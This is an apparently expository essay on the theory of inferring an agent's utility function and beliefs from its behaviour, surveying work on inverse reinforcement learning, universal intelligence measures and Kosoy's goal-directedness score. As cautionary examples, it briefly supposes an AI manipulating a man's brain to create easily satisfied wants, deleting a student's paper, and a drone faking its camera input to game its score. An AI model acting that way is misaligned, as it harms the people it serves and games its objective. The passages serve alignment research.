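Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much can stay open even when the observer knows the agent's utility function. Their example is a medical AI that wants to cure patients and has learned exactly how well two treatments work. The observer wants to know which one it will choose for patients who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure. The AI might have either of two causal models, which agree perfectly about every patient so far:

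| | Cured by treatment A | Cured by treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients so far, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B for the new patients, and one with the second model will choose A. The data limit the possibilities a little. Across all the models that fit, the AI might think B is anywhere from 80 percentage points better than A to 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice completely, which is easier if the new condition was already common in the data. If the AI learns only that something has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out anything.

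Someone who has the AI's program can run it on a description of a patient on the second drug and see what it chooses, instead of predicting the choice. If it chooses A, and the observer knows that the AI wants to cure people, they can rule out the first model. Without that knowledge, they can't tell which model the AI has. It might have the second model and want to cure patients, or have the first model and want something else for patients on the second drug.

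Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a substitute for the cure. If at least 90% of cured patients count as successes by the AI's standard, the limits on its opinion of B widen to 82 points better and 64 points worse. If the observer doesn't know how that standard relates to the cure, the limits are 100 points in each direction, so the past data don't narrow the range at all.

### Why the two methods don't combine

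An observer who knows neither the agent's utilities nor its beliefs can't find both by combining the two methods, because each method requires the other's result as input. When an agent is indifferent between a gamble and a sure thing, that indifference fixes the product of a probability and a utility, but not either one separately. Amin and Singh know the probability and divide by it to get the utility, while Richens and Everitt know the utility and divide by it to get the probability.

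Using the methods in turn can even make a mistaken assumption look confirmed. The experimenter who assumed that the robot knew the lever's odds concluded that it valued the hall as much as the kitchen. If they now take that utility as known and ask what the robot believes, they will find that its choices perfectly fit a belief in the true odds, because a robot with that utility would stay in the hall whatever the odds. The inferred utility and belief are consistent with each other, but both are wrong.

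A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives both a unique utility function and a unique set of beliefs from an agent's preferences. But it needs a ranking of all the actions the agent could take, and a policy shows only which action ranks first. It also assumes that the agent is highly consistent and that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and the pizza drone's behaviour couldn't confirm the second assumption. Even a successful fit may not mean much, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, it might be possible to assign specific beliefs and a utility function in this way to a program that picks its actions at random.

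## Does preferring simple explanations settle the matter when the agent makes mistakes?

Amin and Singh could measure a robot's rewards so precisely because they assumed that it always takes the best option. If an agent makes mistakes, the observer has to work out both what it wants and how well it pursues that, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an observer who chooses the simplest combination won't find the right one.

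### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent's way of pursuing its goals as a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns an optimal policy for any reward function, while a short-sighted one returns a policy that collects nearby rewards and misses larger ones further off. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, so an agent with that planner and reward function would follow π exactly.

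They make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's whole policy. The observer can then predict everything the agent will do, so watching it for longer would add nothing.

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A woman's behaviour in every situation she could face is therefore compatible with her wanting money, wanting poverty, or wanting nothing. They compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

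An AI can't get around the theorem by playing safe. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its expected total reward and that of the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because replacing any reward function R with its negative, −R, turns the best policies into the worst. The AI's regret under R plus its regret under −R therefore equals the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the two regrets must be half that gap or more.

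Suppose the AI chooses a button in each of 20 rounds, and one colour is worth 1 while the other is worth −1. If it picks the wrong colour every time, its regret is 40. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 20 whichever colour is right, and no policy can guarantee less.

### Simple pairs that give the wrong answer

A planner that ignores its input looks like exactly the sort of contrived hypothesis that a preference for simplicity should reject. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its description complexity K, and they construct three degenerate pairs that fit any deterministic policy π:

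- A planner that ignores reward and always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with the behaviour-matching reward of 1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the behaviour-matching reward multiplied by −1.

They can also turn any compatible pair into its opposite. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If p and R fit the agent, then −p and −R fit it too, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, the same behavior fits a person who wants to be healthy and is fairly good at achieving it, or one who wants to be ill and is very bad at achieving it.

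The proof that these degenerate pairs are simple starts from the simplest compatible pair, whose shortest description is m bits long. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy π, so a few extra instructions turn the description of the pair into a description of π. A few more wrap π in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. To build the greedy pair instead, a short test of whether an action matches π gives the behaviour-matching reward, and the greedy planner is a loop that finds the largest number in a list. If none of these constructions adds more than c bits, each degenerate pair takes at most m + c bits, and no compatible pair takes fewer than m.

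The same reasoning applies to the opposite pair. Negating both the planner and its reward adds at most c bits of complexity, and negating them again restores the original pair, so the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits.

The button program, for example, presses blue in rounds 7 and 13 and green in the other 18. The table lists five pairs that fit this program and, for each, the button that a helpful AI would cover before the program's next press. The negated rewards have 1 added to them to avoid minus signs, which doesn't affect which presses are best because the number of rounds is fixed.

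| Planner | Reward | Cover in round 7 | Cover in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better button, except in rounds 7 and 13 | 1 for green | Blue | Blue |
| Ignores reward; presses blue in rounds 7 and 13, green otherwise | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
| Always picks the better button | 1 for blue in rounds 7 and 13, 1 for green otherwise | Green | Blue |
| Always picks the worse button | 1 for green in rounds 7 and 13, 1 for blue otherwise | Blue | Green |
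| Picks the worse button, except in rounds 7 and 13 | 1 for blue | Green | Green |

Every pair has to specify rounds 7 and 13, which takes about 8 bits, and the rest of each description is a few words long. The total length is about the same whether those 8 bits go in the planner, as a list of mistakes, or in the reward function, as a list of tastes. But the choice of pair changes what the AI does, and the five pairs between them lead to every possible combination of covers for the two rounds.

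The behaviour-matching reward in the third row is also the second of the two plausible candidates for the program's goal in the original example, the one by which the program scores a perfect 20.

### How strong is the result?

The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the short constructions above are short. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. This doesn't seem like a serious weakness, because someone would already need to know the right pair to choose a language that favors it.

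A bigger gap is that the theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the right pair is any more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but their arguments are mostly informal.

They first point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to get all these details right. They also argue that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Choosing one judgement therefore, they argue, adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to read preferences off behaviour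 without finding one.

None of this shows that the right pair is more complex than the alternatives. A person's policy is intricate too, and the shortest description of it might well be an account of what they want and how they go wrong. Extra information also doesn't always make a description longer. A rule for multiplication is shorter than a printed table of a million products, even though it also gives products missing from the table. And the argument from long failure would apply equally to physics, where people don't take it as evidence against preferring simple laws.

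Even if the right pair were the simplest, small gaps in length could matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, a pair that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. But changing the programming language can easily change a description's length by 10 bits, so an AI's choice between making someone healthy and making them ill shouldn't depend on a gap of that size. For opposite pairs, there may be no gap, since "always picks the worse button" is no longer than "always picks the better button".

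This problem also differs from physics in that the AI needs to know which of the five pairs in the table is right, even though all five predict the program perfectly. In physics, two theories that make the same predictions in every possible experiment are equally useful to an engineer.

Other ways of measuring simplicity don't do much better. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner, and limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward. Counting computing time doesn't help much either. The greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for each action it compares, which doubles the running time when there are two buttons. But one standard measure adds only the logarithm of the running time, so doubling it adds one bit. If the measure adds the running time itself, a planner that can read the reward function's code can avoid the extra time by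 detecting the behaviour-matching reward and running the policy just once.

Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, the planner could ignore reward in rounds 1 to 10 and be greedy in rounds 11 to 20, while the reward matches the agent's behaviour only in rounds 11 to 20. The planner would then contain the blue press in round 7, and the reward would contain the one in round 13.

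### Assuming what counts as a mistake

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. These assumptions have to specify which reward functions are more likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them, combined with data, will be enough, and they sketch one approach that looks at the agent's internal code as well as its behaviour.

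The button example needs both kinds. Suppose we assume that the program does better by its own reward than a coin toss would, which is a weak assumption about its rationality. By a reward for green, it scores 18 when a coin would average 10, so that pair survives. A reward for blue goes, because the program scores only 2, and so does the anti-greedy pair, by which it scores 0. The zero reward goes as well, because the program and the coin tie. (Kosoy's score g makes a similar comparison.)

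The behaviour-matching reward passes this test with 20 out of 20. To rule it out, we need an assumption about the reward, such as that a green press is worth the same in every round. That assumption leaves only the first row of the table.

Either assumption could be false. Someone who buys shares when they are expensive and sells them in a panic may do worse than they would by tossing a coin, and still want money. If the program's owner earns a bonus for blue in rounds 7 and 13, assuming that every round is alike will make the AI block the two most valuable presses.

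An AI that can influence people also needs an assumption about manipulation, because a person's policy includes what they would do if drugged or threatened. Suppose an AI can alter a man's brain so that he devotes himself to tapping his knee once an hour. He might be rational throughout, with a reward function that favours knee-tapping whenever someone has altered him. Or he might still want what he wanted before, but the alteration stops him from pursuing it properly. Both explanations fit his behaviour in every situation.

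Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small probability on the first explanation can be enough to lead the AI to alter the man. Suppose his ordinary life is worth 60 by his ordinary wants and would be worth 59.8 with the tapping, while a life of tapping is worth 100 by the altered wants. If the AI gives the altered wants a 1% chance of being his real ones, altering him has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 ≈ 60.2, which is more than 60, so the AI alters him. The AI chose the alteration partly because it creates a want that is easy to satisfy. Most people would consider that a good reason to disregard the want, but doing so requires another normative assumption.

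### Learning the planner from many tasks

An observer could try to learn the agent's mistakes from data instead of assuming particular ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student presumably underestimated the work. But if an AI attributes the behaviour to a taste for short-term pleasures, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

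Shah and colleagues first assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out the planner that ignores reward if the agent ever behaves differently in two identical mazes because it wants different things in them. If every maze is different, the observer also has to assume that the planner is too simple to memorise a route through each one. Shah and colleagues let reward depend only on the agent's location, which excludes the original behaviour-matching reward. However, a similar explanation still fits, in which the planner looks one step ahead and the rewards rise with each square along the agent's route.

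The opposite pair also remains, as Shah and colleagues point out, because an agent that always minimises reward is just as consistent as one that always maximises it. So they also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what it wants in some of the tasks. Either assumption rules out the opposite pair, and near-optimality also counts against the planner that looks only one step ahead. But both assumptions are normative, and the second requires somebody to have already solved the problem for some of the tasks.

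Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated agent in 14-by-14 mazes. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks, some couldn't see far ahead, and half of them also chose noisily. A neural network learned the planner, and the researchers then measured how much real reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward:

| How the observer models the planner | Average share of the possible reward |
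|---|---|
| Assumes the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes the agent is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. Without the push towards optimality, nothing led the network to favour the right reward over its opposite, and it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

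Shah and colleagues ran these simulations with the neural networks of 2019, and found that their network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. A better network might fix that, but it wouldn't provide the missing assumption. They concluded that observers would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

Known biases can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with a reward in one direction and a larger one in the other. A rational person retreats from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer therefore learns more from the optimist than from a rational person, but only if the observer knows about the optimism.

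### Getting the planner slightly wrong

An observer who assumes a particular planner rules out every pair with a different one, including pairs whose planner ignores reward or pursues the opposite of what it wants. The behaviour-matching reward remains, since it fits a perfectly rational planner. The observer must also now worry that the assumed planner will never be exactly right.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They found that the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error. An observer who assumes the noisily rational planner, which is the exponential model, can still learn which policies are optimal if the noise has a different form, as long as the agent takes its best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes. To learn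 how all policies rank, the observer can be wrong only about the amount of noise, because that error only rescales the rewards.

Assuming noisy rationality protects the observer against random slips, but the button program's slips aren't random. If it wants green but reliably presses blue in round 7, it never takes its best action in that round, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that it wants blue there.

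The observer can also get the discount factor wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong discount factor may not give similar optimal policies to the true one, however close the two factors are. In 2022, they had presumed that close discount factors would give similar optimal policies.

Consider a robot that prefers the kitchen to the hall by 0.5 units. Its real discount factor is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. One reward function that fits gives the robot 89.5 for choosing the kitchen and subtracts 100 at the next step for being there. The observer values the later penalty at 0.89 × 100 = 89 now, so the kitchen is better by 0.5, as observed. But if an AI then plans with the correct discount factor, the penalty is worth 90, the hall is better by 0.5, and the AI sends the robot there.

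Small errors about the environment can do the same, much as calm air distinguished the drone's two sets of parcel rewards. If the reward is −99 for the balcony and 100 for the street, raising the chance that the parcel lands on the balcony from 50% to 51% lowers the average reward from 0.5 to −1.49.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that, for standard planners, any error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of each action's outcomes makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only exception is that an error in the discount factor doesn't matter in an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

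They also prove that if a planner responds smoothly to changes in reward, tiny errors in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1. For example, an agent that chooses green 50.1% of the time seems to want green, while one that chooses it 49.9% of the time seems to want blue. An AI that gets such a preference backwards does the agent very little harm, because the agent is nearly indifferent. In the noisy model with the noise setting at 1, an agent that chooses green 50.1% of the time values it only 0.004 units above blue.

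The errors from a wrong discount factor can be much worse, but they come from strange reward functions, such as one that gives a reward of 89.5 followed by a penalty of 100. An observer who considers only small or simple rewards might avoid these errors. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates could help if the true reward is still among them.

The maze experiments suggest that the typical error may be smaller than the worst case. A standard planning algorithm that treated the agents as rational still recovered 97.5% of the possible reward from overconfident agents that didn't choose noisily. Shah and colleagues think this assumption works in such cases because the agents usually still end up at the best square despite their biases. But the same algorithm recovered only 9% from an agent whose only fault was choosing noisily. So assuming the wrong planner can still give good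 results, but an observer would need to know quite a lot about the agent's mistakes to predict when.

### Inferring values from other values

Even an observer with the right planner will never see how a person responds to most of the things they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had the chance to run away from one. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have one. He can predict this because people value most things for their effects on a smaller number of things they value more fundamentally, such as health.

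His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value of o in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her chance of flu is 10% with a vaccination and 30% without. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, it is worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

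De Font-Reaulx's structure improves on a method that assigns a reward to vaccination itself because Miriam got vaccinated. An AI using that reward would keep arranging flu vaccinations for her after flu had died out. With this structure, the AI would stop, and it could also infer that she would welcome other ways to avoid flu.

The structure alone doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. The formula still holds if we multiply all of Miriam's values by −1, because each Impact term changes sign too. The reversed Miriam wants flu, values vaccination at −20, and gets vaccinated because she is bad at getting what she wants. Setting every value to zero also satisfies the formula. De Font-Reaulx excludes both readings by assuming that people act effectively to get what they want, which is a normative assumption about the planner.

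A behaviour-matching reward also satisfies the formula if Miriam values each of her actions for its own sake. The structure gives a reason to doubt that reading. If she gets vaccinated, washes her hands and avoids colleagues who cough, a single dislike of flu explains all three. But this argument again relies on a preference for simple explanations, which favours the dislike of flu only if the observer has already decided that Miriam is fairly rational.

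De Font-Reaulx intends his proposal to solve the problem of unseen values, and he treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem. His formula doesn't determine which of a person's values an AI should serve when that person's beliefs are false, and he leaves the question open. His example is a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. The formula gives smoking a positive value based on the smoker's own beliefs, but might give it a negative one based on the AI's better-informed beliefs.

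## How can intelligence be scored against a candidate utility function?

Assuming that the button program does better than a coin toss ruled out several explanations of its behaviour. Kosoy's score g measures the same kind of comparison in bits. It grew out of earlier attempts to measure intelligence, and most of its parts are there because of how those attempts failed.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

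*Universal Intelligence* scores a policy π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments that never pay more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1 and they don't need a discount factor. K(μ) is the description complexity of the environment, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

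A policy scores well if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learner that records which actions have worked best, and usually repeats them, scores higher. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test.

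In this measure, the environment sets the goal by sending a reward with each observation. Suppose two environments are equally complex, and one gives a reward of 1/20 for each green press while the other gives the same reward for each blue press. The button program ignores rewards, so it collects 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A program that always presses green collects 1 and 0, and one that tosses a coin collects 0.5 and 0.5 on average. All three total 1. A program that presses green once and then sticks to whichever colour is rewarded collects 1 and 0.95, for a total of 1.95.

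So Υ favours agents that will pursue any goal the environment rewards. An agent with a fixed goal gets no credit for pursuing it in an environment that rewards something else, and the goal can't be inferred from its score.

We can easily replace the rewards with a utility function U of our choice. But *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, an essay Kosoy wrote under the name Squark, points out that for some choices of U, a very simple agent is optimal without doing anything we would call intelligent. If U is constant, for example, an agent that does nothing gets the maximum score.

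### How much depends on the universal machine?

K depends on the programming language, or more formally on the *universal machine* that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, but K is in an exponent in Υ, so even a small constant can greatly change how much an environment counts.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much damage a badly chosen prior can do. They start with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and any prior M that gives some weight to every computable environment. They then construct an environment that behaves exactly as M predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. A new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and gives M the remaining ε/(1 + ε), where ε can be as small as we like.

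If ε is 0.1, the weights are about 0.909 and 0.091. An agent that departs from π gets nothing in the first case and at most 1 in the second, so it can expect at most 0.091. If it stays with π, it can expect whatever π earns under M. If that is more than 0.1, an agent with the new prior will never depart from π. It will also never discover that hell isn't real, because both parts of the prior predict the same observations for an agent that follows π.

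Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still gives every computable environment some weight, which is the only requirement for a universal prior. Under a suitable dogmatic prior, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible Υ. Under another prior, AIXI scores below ε while some other policy scores above 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

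These priors are contrived, and a natural choice of universal machine might exclude them, but Leike and Hutter knew of no convincing way to define "natural". They also contrast intelligence with prediction, where a change of machine adds only a limited number of errors. A bad predictor sees its errors and corrects them, but an agent that expects an action to lead to hell never takes that action, so it never learns that it was wrong.

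### Scoring a program by what happens in the world

Legg and Hutter's agent also sits outside its environment, so nothing that happens there can damage it, whereas a dropped anvil would break a drone. If the utility function depends only on what the agent does and observes, the agent may do best by faking its observations. A pizza drone scored on whether its camera shows a happy customer could hold a photograph of one in front of the lens.

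*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had proposed a measure that dealt with the first problem. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes this measure as treating the agent as part of the universe's starting state, such as the contents of a computer that controls a robot. Kosoy thought this was too general without some limits on how the universe develops.

In 2014, still writing as Squark, Kosoy proposed to score a program by the expected value of a utility function over the whole physical universe, given that the agent runs that program. Her formula uses an ideal universe and a physical one. In the ideal universe, the agent's computer always works correctly, which defines what it means for the agent to run a particular program. The utility function applies to the physical universe, where the computer can break. The formula averages over possible laws of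 physics, with more weight on simple ones, and over possible answers to unsettled mathematical questions about the program. The score is roughly how good a decision it was, by that utility function, to build the agent with that program.

The utility function then has to give a value to every possible universe, including ones with strange physics. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants gliders, which are small moving patterns in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. If some cells in a universe break these rules, the agent can apply its utility function to the cells that obey them and give the others a fixed value, such as zero.

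Kosoy also proposed a generic version that doesn't need a particular utility function. The agent's computer starts with a storage device that the agent can read, which contains a program for computing a utility function. The score averages over what the device might contain, so it measures how well the agent serves whatever utility function someone gives it. This is useful for comparing AI systems that take instructions. But neither a person nor the button program has such a device, so the generic score can't help an observer infer their utility functions.

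### When is a policy goal-directed?

Some years later, Kosoy returned to the question of whether an agent's policy alone could show that it has goals. Her definition, developed from two failed attempts, fixes neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs.

Every policy is optimal for some prior ζ and some utility function U, so this kind of optimality can't distinguish goal-directed policies from others. U can be the behaviour-matching function, or ζ can predict disaster whenever the agent departs from the policy.

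The next attempt requires ζ and U to be simple. Because K is only fixed up to a constant, "simple" has to mean much simpler than the policy. This matches a common intuition that describing something in terms of beliefs and goals is worthwhile when a short description of them accounts for a lot of complicated behaviour. But "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is also a description of the policy. Its length is K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant, so the policy can't be much more complex than the prior and utility function that explain it.

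Kosoy's solution was to charge for computation as well as length. Her cost C has five parts:

- the length of the program that builds the agent's decision-making circuit
- the size of that circuit, which stands for running time
- the memory the circuit uses
- the time it takes to build the circuit
- the memory it takes to build it

For a machine-learning system, the last two would be the resources used in training, and the second and third would be the resources used to run the trained system. C is a weighted sum of the five. It uses the logarithms of the two times, so trying all 2^n possible answers to a problem adds about as much to C as storing an n-bit answer.

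Consider a puzzle that takes 100 bits to state and has a single answer of 1,000 bits. A proposed answer is easy to check, but suppose the quickest way to find the right one is to try them all. A program that enters the right answer must either store it, which takes about 1,000 bits, or search for it, which takes up to 2^1,000 attempts. Since complexity now includes the logarithm of running time as well as program length, either method adds up to about 1,000 bits. The utility function "1 for solving the puzzle, 0 otherwise" has a complexity of only about 100 bits. The goal is therefore much simpler than the behaviour it explains, which couldn't happen when complexity measured only length.

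In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, for g above 0, if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of following π if ζ describes the world correctly, so the first part selects the rivals that do at least as well as π. C(π′) is the cost of such a rival, and C(U) is the cost of the utility function. ζ₀ is a standard simplicity prior, which gives each environment a probability proportional to 2^(−C).

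D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, weighted by ζ₀, of the logarithm of the ratio of each hypothesis's probability under ζ₀ to its probability under ζ. It is zero if the two priors are the same and infinite if ζ rules out a hypothesis that ζ₀ allows. Kosoy includes it to penalize strange beliefs.

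So every policy that does as well as π must take at least g more bits to specify than the goal and beliefs that explain π. For the puzzle solver, we can set ζ equal to ζ₀, which makes the divergence zero. Every policy that solves the puzzle takes about 1,000 bits to specify and the goal takes about 100, so g is about 900.

The behaviour-matching function, which rewards exactly what π does, fails this test. Since π does as well as itself, it is one of the policies it is compared with, so g can't be more than C(π) − C(U). For the behaviour-matching function, C(U) is about equal to C(π), which leaves g near zero. One reader objected that anything that lowers C(U) would also lower C(π), so the difference could never become large. Kosoy replied that this is true of the behaviour-matching function, which is why her definition excludes it, but that C(U) can be far lower than C(π) for other utility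 functions.

The button program also fails, at least if its beliefs are ζ₀. If the reward is for pressing green, the policy "always press green" does better and has a very short description. If the reward switches to blue in rounds 7 and 13, the program is perfect, but the reward takes about as long to describe as the program. Failure seems like the right result for a program that presses buttons from a list.

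Kosoy later noticed that the definition can work without penalizing computation if ζ₀ is the *Solomonoff prior*, which weights every computable environment by its description length. No program can compute this prior, so "the optimal policy for U and ζ₀" is no longer a short program, and K can replace C throughout. A policy that no computable policy can match has infinite g, and Kosoy calls it perfectly goal-directed. Changing the universal machine shifts this version of g by at most a constant, which is a big improvement on Υ. However, the puzzle solver now scores about zero, because a very short program can find the answer by trying every possible answer.

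### A loophole in the prior

The divergence term doesn't seem to stop anyone from hiding the policy in the prior, although Kosoy believed it would. D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is large when ζ assigns very little probability to hypotheses that have substantial probability under ζ₀, but adding complicated new hypotheses to ζ barely increases it. If ζ is an equal mixture of ζ₀ and another distribution, the divergence is at most 1 bit, however complicated the other distribution is.

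Suppose a program recites a list of 1,000 coin tosses by pressing green for heads and blue for tails. Let U be 1 if a certain lamp is on at the end and 0 otherwise. Let the prior ζ be half ζ₀ and half an environment in which the lamp stays on while the presses match the list and goes out for good at the first mismatch. In that environment, the program is sure to keep the lamp on. Another program that gets one press wrong loses 0.5 in expected utility there and can't gain as much as 0.5 in the other half of the prior. So any program that does as well must reproduce the whole list, which takes about 1,000 bits. Subtracting perhaps 50 bits for the utility function and 1 for the prior gives the program a g of roughly 950, even though it only recites random tosses.

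This is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior again. With their weights and ε = 0.1, the divergence is at most log₂ 11 (about 3.5 bits) for any policy.

Swapping the two priors in the divergence would penalize the complicated half, but only in proportion to its weight. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe and has half the weight would add about 500 bits to the divergence, and the reciting program would still get a g of over 400. It seems safer to keep the prior fixed.

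### The score g

Once ζ and U are both fixed, the number that matters is how hard it is to find a policy that does as well as the agent's. Kosoy noted that this is essentially what Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, calls optimisation power. Yudkowsky asks what share of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one that happened, and counts how many times we would have to halve the whole set to get down to that share. If we treat policies as the outcomes, this gives

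g = −log₂ Pr[E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U]]

where π′ is a policy drawn at random from a distribution ξ, the *baseline*. If one baseline policy in eight does at least as well as the agent, g is 3 bits, and each further bit halves that share.

For the button program, the simplest baseline tosses a fair coin in each round, which makes all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 presses equally likely. Of these, 190 have exactly 18 green presses, 20 have exactly 19 and one has all 20. So 211 sequences score at least as high as the program under a reward for green, and g is log₂(1,048,576/211), or about 12.3 bits.

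| Utility function | Program's score | Sequences that do at least as well | g in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each green press | 18 out of 20 | 211 | 12.3 |
| 1 for blue in rounds 7 and 13, 1 for green otherwise | 20 out of 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 for each blue press | 2 out of 20 | 1,048,555 | 0.00003 |
| 1 in total, unless every press is blue | 1 out of 1 | 1,048,575 | 0.000001 |
| 0 for everything | 0 out of 0 | 1,048,576 | 0 |

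The program achieves the maximum utility under the fourth function, but almost any sequence of presses would too, so g is close to zero. Under the constant function, g is exactly zero because every policy ties with the program, and ties count as doing at least as well. Rescaling or shifting a utility function leaves g unchanged, since g depends only on how the policies rank. We can therefore compare g across utility functions that use different units.

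The behaviour-matching function has the highest g in the table, so Kosoy's method for inferring a utility function also takes the function's complexity into account.

Kosoy suggests a baseline that favours simple policies, which changes the scores a great deal. Suppose such a baseline produces "always green" with probability 1/32 and the button program's exact sequence with probability 1/32,768. Under the reward for green, g is now at most 5 bits, because "always green" alone accounts for 1/32 of the baseline. Under the reward that switches colour, g is 15 bits. A simple policy can never get a high score with this baseline, because the baseline draws that policy too often.

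This gives some protection against dogmatic priors. Even if any action leads to hell under ζ, a program that does nothing gets a g of only a few bits. But g still depends on ζ. Under Leike and Hutter's prior against AIXI, an agent goes to hell if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and otherwise gets a reward of 1 forever. If half the baseline policies start with a different action, AIXI's g is at most 1 bit. Fixing the prior closes the loophole for the program that recites coin tosses, as long as nobody chose the prior with that program in mind. But someone has to choose the prior, and with it a universal machine.

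High scores are also hard to measure. An observer who estimates g by sampling from the baseline needs about 2^g draws to find one policy as good as the agent's. This is about a million draws for 20 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits. To show that an agent has a g of 100, the observer would need a mathematical argument.

### The version for a program in the physical world

So far, g takes a policy and an environment as separate things. The article *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which presents Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents as programs that physics runs, defines g for a program G:

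g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G\*, ζ)]

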